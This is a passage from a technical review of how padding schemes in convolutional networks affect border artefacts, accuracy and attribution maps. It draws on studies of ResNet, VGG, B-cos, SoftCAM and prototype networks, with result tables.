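Reflect padding skips the end pixel and copies its neighbour, so in a row that starts a, b, the first cell adds up b, a and b. The end pixel still has only two routes, and its neighbour has four. Alsallakh and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-19, with too few routes at the border and too many along a line just inside it. Partial convolution behaves similarly.

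Replicate padding fills the border by repeating the end pixel. It matches symmetric padding for a kernel of width 3, but a kernel of width 5 needs two extra values on each side. Replicate padding then gives counts of 6, 4, 5, 4, 6 after one layer, while symmetric padding gives 5 everywhere.

Equal path counts do not guarantee equal gradients. With the kernel (−2, 1, 2), the gradient of the summed output is 1 at every interior pixel. Under symmetric padding it is −3 at the left end and 5 at the right end, further from 1 than the −1 and 3 that zero padding gives. Each end pixel has as many paths as an interior pixel, but two of them use the same outer weight and none uses the other. Only circular padding gives every pixel a gradient of 1 here, because each pixel is multiplied by each weight exactly once.

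The border signal also depends on the padding. If a feature map has the same value everywhere, reflect, symmetric, replicate and circular padding all extend it with that value, so the next map is constant too. A blank image therefore produces no lines. Partial convolution, which rescales the output at the border to make up for the missing cells, does not guarantee this. For a row of ones and the kernel (−1, 1, 1), an interior cell is 1, while the left end is 2 with zero padding and 3 with partial convolution. Rescaling works well only when the missing weights are similar to the remaining ones.

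Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the feature maps of ResNet-18 over 20 random images for each padding method. Zero padding produced lines that grew stronger and less symmetrical with depth, while circular, symmetric, reflect and partial-convolution padding greatly reduced them. Distribution padding, which slightly enlarges the feature map to fill the border, produced its own artefacts, which grew inwards.

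Circular padding joins opposite edges of the image, so a cell at the left can respond to a dog at the right. A class activation map would then highlight the wrong side of the photograph. The join is natural in a full panorama but creates an artificial edge in most other pictures.

### Retraining with one more row and column

Uneven padding is easier to remove than zero padding itself, because a ResNet only needs an image of a suitable size. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five networks on ImageNet with 225 × 225 images instead of 224 × 224. They added one row and one column of a constant value, on randomly chosen sides, so the larger images contained no extra information. The percentages of images that each network classified correctly were:

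| Image size | MobileNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 68.19 | 69.93 | 73.30 | 75.65 | 77.37 |
| 225 × 225 | 68.80 | 70.27 | 73.72 | 76.01 | 77.67 |

The gains in accuracy are small, between 0.30 and 0.61 percentage points, but all five networks improved. The average kernels also became much more symmetrical. Padding all sides equally may not account for the whole gain in accuracy, because the last feature map of a ResNet also grows from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8 cells at 225 × 225. VGG-16, which does not pad its pooling layers, had symmetrical kernels at both image sizes, and its accuracy did not depend on the size. But its last feature map has the same number of cells at both sizes, so this result does not rule out the larger feature map as a cause of the gains.

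Changing the padding method can also make the kernels symmetrical. Alsallakh and colleagues trained ResNets on 224 × 224 images with circular padding or partial convolution. The average kernels of these networks were highly symmetrical, even though the layers still used the padding unevenly.

This retraining experiment did not measure attribution maps, but one effect of the input size on Grad-CAM can be calculated. At 224 × 224, each cell of ResNet-50's enlarged map appears about 16 pixels to the right of and below the centre of its receptive field. At 225 × 225, the field centres lie at 0, 32 and so on up to 224 along each axis, so they cover the image symmetrically. The usual enlargement then places the outermost cells about 14 pixels too close to the middle and the central ones almost correctly. Another common setting, which aligns the outermost cells with the outermost pixels, places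 every cell exactly over the centre of its field at this size.

### Mirror padding in the traffic-light detector

Alsallakh and colleagues tested padding more directly by switching the detector with the blind spot from zero to symmetric padding. It could then detect traffic lights in the band where it had missed them. Its score became nearly constant across the image, apart from a regular variation caused by the detector's grid of positions. Lights near the right and bottom borders remained difficult to detect because the image size still produced uneven padding.

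They then retrained the detector with the new padding and measured its average precision, which combines the share of real lights it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least a set fraction of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Required overlap | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
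| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

At an overlap of 0.50, the gain is more than seven percentage points, far larger than in ImageNet classification. This is probably because the detector must find small objects anywhere in the frame, while ImageNet photographs mostly show large objects away from the border. The smaller gain at 0.20 suggests that part of the improvement comes from placing boxes more accurately.

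This experiment links padding to the detector's errors more firmly than the feature maps alone could, but it doesn't show how an attribution map for the same road scene would change. The detector's score for a light at each position describes its performance across many images, whereas an attribution map divides up the score for one image.

### What zero padding has in its favour

Alsallakh and colleagues write that zero padding can make training and inference as much as 50% faster than other methods, but they give no timings. Gavrikov and Keuper timed a single 3 × 3 convolution with 32 filters on a 32 × 32 input. It took 56 microseconds with zero padding, 74 with replicate, 77 with reflect and 133 with circular. Zero padding was not the fastest when they timed the padding step alone, so they suggest its advantage comes from optimised software.

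The alternatives to zero padding did not improve accuracy in their small ResNet on CIFAR-10. With 3 × 3 kernels, zero padding reached 90.26% and the others 90.10% to 90.15%. Removing the padding lowered accuracy to 87.19%. Zero padding was also the most robust to a standard set of adversarial attacks. When they trained the networks to resist such attacks, reflect padding was more accurate than zero padding on unaltered images (73.11% against 71.84%).

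*Partial Convolution based Padding* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, reflect and replicate padding performed about as well as zero padding or worse, while partial convolution improved the accuracy of VGG and ResNet networks. It also reports that networks trained with zero padding lost a lot of accuracy when the padding was changed only at inference. Swapping the padding in a trained network is therefore a poor test of how padding affects its explanation maps, since the maps might change because the network no longer works properly.

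Weakening the border signal can also remove position information that a network needs. In *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020), a network that labels every pixel became less robust to most kinds of image degradation when reflect padding replaced zero padding. With an explicit positional encoding, which supplies location as a separate input, it matched a zero-padded network with the same encoding. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* likewise suggests that networks using its smoother padding on photographs of objects might need another source of location information.

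### Few comparisons of the maps themselves

Few studies have compared attribution maps across types of padding. Szabó and Horváth's experiment with shifted digits and circular padding comes close. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* names zero padding as one source of centre bias, but its abstract gives no effect sizes.

Gavrikov and Keuper's class activation maps cover four types of padding, but they show only how an attack moves the highlights, not whether the highlights on an ordinary photograph differ between networks with zero padding and those with reflect padding.

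Comparing two trained networks would not settle this either. If one with zero padding highlights a strip of sky and one with symmetric padding doesn't, the cause might be their different starting weights, an effect Woerl and colleagues measured. A convincing test would be to train many networks with each type of padding, compare their average maps, and check that their predictions for the photographs agree.

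### Changing the downsampling or the head

Researchers have studied checkerboards by changing the architecture and looking at the resulting maps. Kim, Choi and colleagues did this with strided layers, as did Herdt and colleagues.

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) reports the same problem in networks that provide their own explanations. For a given image $x$, the response of each unit $j$ in a B-cos network is a weighted sum of the input, with weights $W_j(x)$ that depend on the image. The map shows each pixel's part of that sum:

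$$
s_j(x)=W_j(x)\odot x .
$$

A convolution with a stride of $d$ is equivalent to one with a stride of 1 followed by keeping only every $d$th cell. Discarding the other cells leaves a grid pattern in the weights $W_j(x)$, which then appears in the map. The study reduces this pattern by replacing the step with ASAP, a downsampling method that removes detail too fine for the lower resolution. The pattern accurately reflected the network's uneven treatment of pixels, so the remedy had to change the network.

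Berens's SoftCAM changes the head instead. It turns the feature maps into one evidence map per class, then averages each map to get the class score. In a ResNet, this only reverses the order of two linear steps, so the same weights would give the same scores and the same map as the original CAM. In VGG-16, SoftCAM replaces dense layers that treat each position differently, which removes the weighting error that lets Grad-CAM assign attribution to disconnected cells.

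Accuracy changed little on three medical image datasets. The largest drop was on chest X-rays, where ResNet-50 fell from 95.3% to 94.2%. Adding a penalty on the size of the evidence values led to fewer highlighted regions, usually a subset of those highlighted without the penalty.

With ResNet-50, the penalised version of SoftCAM matched doctors' markings better than the other methods in most comparisons, but Guided Backpropagation did best on retinal photographs when Berens considered only the three highest-ranked patches. Guided Backpropagation fails the parameter-randomisation test, so agreement with the doctors does not prove that a map reflects what the network learned. SoftCAM leaves the receptive fields as wide as before, so a bright cell may still be responding to something outside its displayed patch.

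### Narrowing what a cell can use

Small receptive fields limit how far a highlight can be from its evidence. BagNet (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) classifies an image from the evidence in many small patches. Each receptive field in BagNet-33 is 33 pixels wide and covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, so the pixels that affect a cell lie at most 16 pixels from the field's centre along each axis, compared with about 98 in VGG-16.

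Narrow receptive fields also keep border signals near the border, which fits Kayhan and van Gemert's finding that BagNet-33 could distinguish positions only near the border. A network with narrow fields can still use the background. If BagNet uses a patch of grass as evidence for a springer spaniel, its map should highlight the grass. Narrow fields may also reduce accuracy somewhat, as they seemed to in PixPNet.

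Sacha and colleagues keep the wide fields and train prototype networks to depend less on pixels outside the highlighted box. Their alignment loss passes each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box set to zero. If $s$ and $\bar s$ are the prototype's similarity maps from the two passes, the loss is

$$
L_{\text{align}}=\lVert s-\bar s\rVert_2 .
$$

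Training adds this to the usual objective with an adjustable weight. The second pass increases training time by about 40% on average.

Their other measure, masking augmentation, costs almost no extra time. It alters half of the training images by covering one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, or by adding noise to them. Each side of a rectangle is between 10% and 50% of the image's width or height. The results on the spatial misalignment benchmark, with the alignment loss at its highest weight of 10 where it was active, include:

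| Network and photographs | Training | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Accuracy before and after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | Ordinary | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | Masking | 16.7 | 5.0 | 78.6, 77.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | Masking and alignment | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5, 74.0 |
| TesNet, birds | Ordinary | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6, 75.8 |
| TesNet, birds | Masking | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6, 81.5 |
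| TesNet, birds | Masking and alignment | 10.0 | 0.8 | 79.3, 77.1 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | Ordinary | 35.3 | 28.4 | 88.1, 78.1 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | Masking | 35.2 | 28.3 | 88.1, 77.8 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | Masking and alignment | 12.5 | 1.3 | 88.0, 86.4 |

On the bird photographs, masking alone produced much of the improvement and also raised accuracy. For ProtoPNet on cars, masking had almost no effect, and only the alignment loss helped. Neither measure helped ProtoPool much, whose location change fell from 31.8% to 30.0% at best. The weight of the alignment loss needs to be chosen carefully, because with both measures and a weight of 10, ProtoTree's accuracy before the attack fell from 82.5% to 72.4%.

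These experiments measure how the explanation changes, but the alignment loss trains the network on nearly the same property that the benchmark tests, and both use the same rule for drawing the box. Masking augmentation does not use the box, so its success on the birds is more persuasive. Neither method changes the theoretical receptive fields, so pixels outside the box can still affect the similarity, though less than before.

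### Changing only the map

A user who cannot retrain the network can still calculate attribution at a different layer. Rao and colleagues split a network in two, treat the first part as preprocessing and attribute the output to the feature maps that enter the second part. At the last convolutional layer, input times gradient and integrated gradients located the correct photograph in a grid of photographs about as well as Grad-CAM did. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over gradient maps therefore comes from explaining fewer layers. Input times gradient at the last convolutional layer, summed over the feature maps, is the same calculation as HiResCAM.

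Computing the map at a later layer avoids much of the noise, but the map then doesn't show which pixels each cell responded to. The grid test hardly penalises this because each photograph in the grid is 224 pixels wide, so a highlight 30 pixels from its evidence will usually still fall on the correct photograph. In a photograph of a dog beside grass, the same error could put the highlight on the grass.

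The other option is to blur a pixel-level map. Rao and colleagues use a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a quarter of the kernel width. On VGG-19, integrated gradients blurred with a 257-pixel kernel (a standard deviation of about 64 pixels) located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. In one grid with a dog and a wolf, the unblurred input-times-gradient map gave positive attribution to both animals. Blurring it with a 129-pixel kernel left positive values only on the dog, which was the class being explained.

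Blurring works when positive and negative values around a piece of evidence add up to its actual contribution. In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, the input-times-gradient values sum to the score minus the contribution of the biases. Rao and colleagues suggest that if the effective receptive field is small, a wide enough blur combines the values that belong together.

The biases become important in networks with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations to centre them on zero. Suppose a layer adds two activations, 6 and 4, to get a score of 10. If batch normalisation first subtracts their average of 5, the layer receives 1 and −1 and needs a bias of 10 to produce the same score. Blurring now cancels the two contributions at that layer, and the whole score comes from a bias that is not tied to any position.

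Rao and colleagues propose this as the reason blurring did not improve input times gradient on ResNet-18. To test it, they added batch normalisation to VGG-19, and a wider blur did not systematically improve the results there either. Blurring still improved integrated gradients on ResNet-18. This is likely because the values in integrated gradients add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline, so the biases do not drop out.

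The blur should come before any step that discards the signs. If software first takes absolute values or removes negative values, the noise can no longer cancel, and the blur only smooths it, leaving any centre bias in place.
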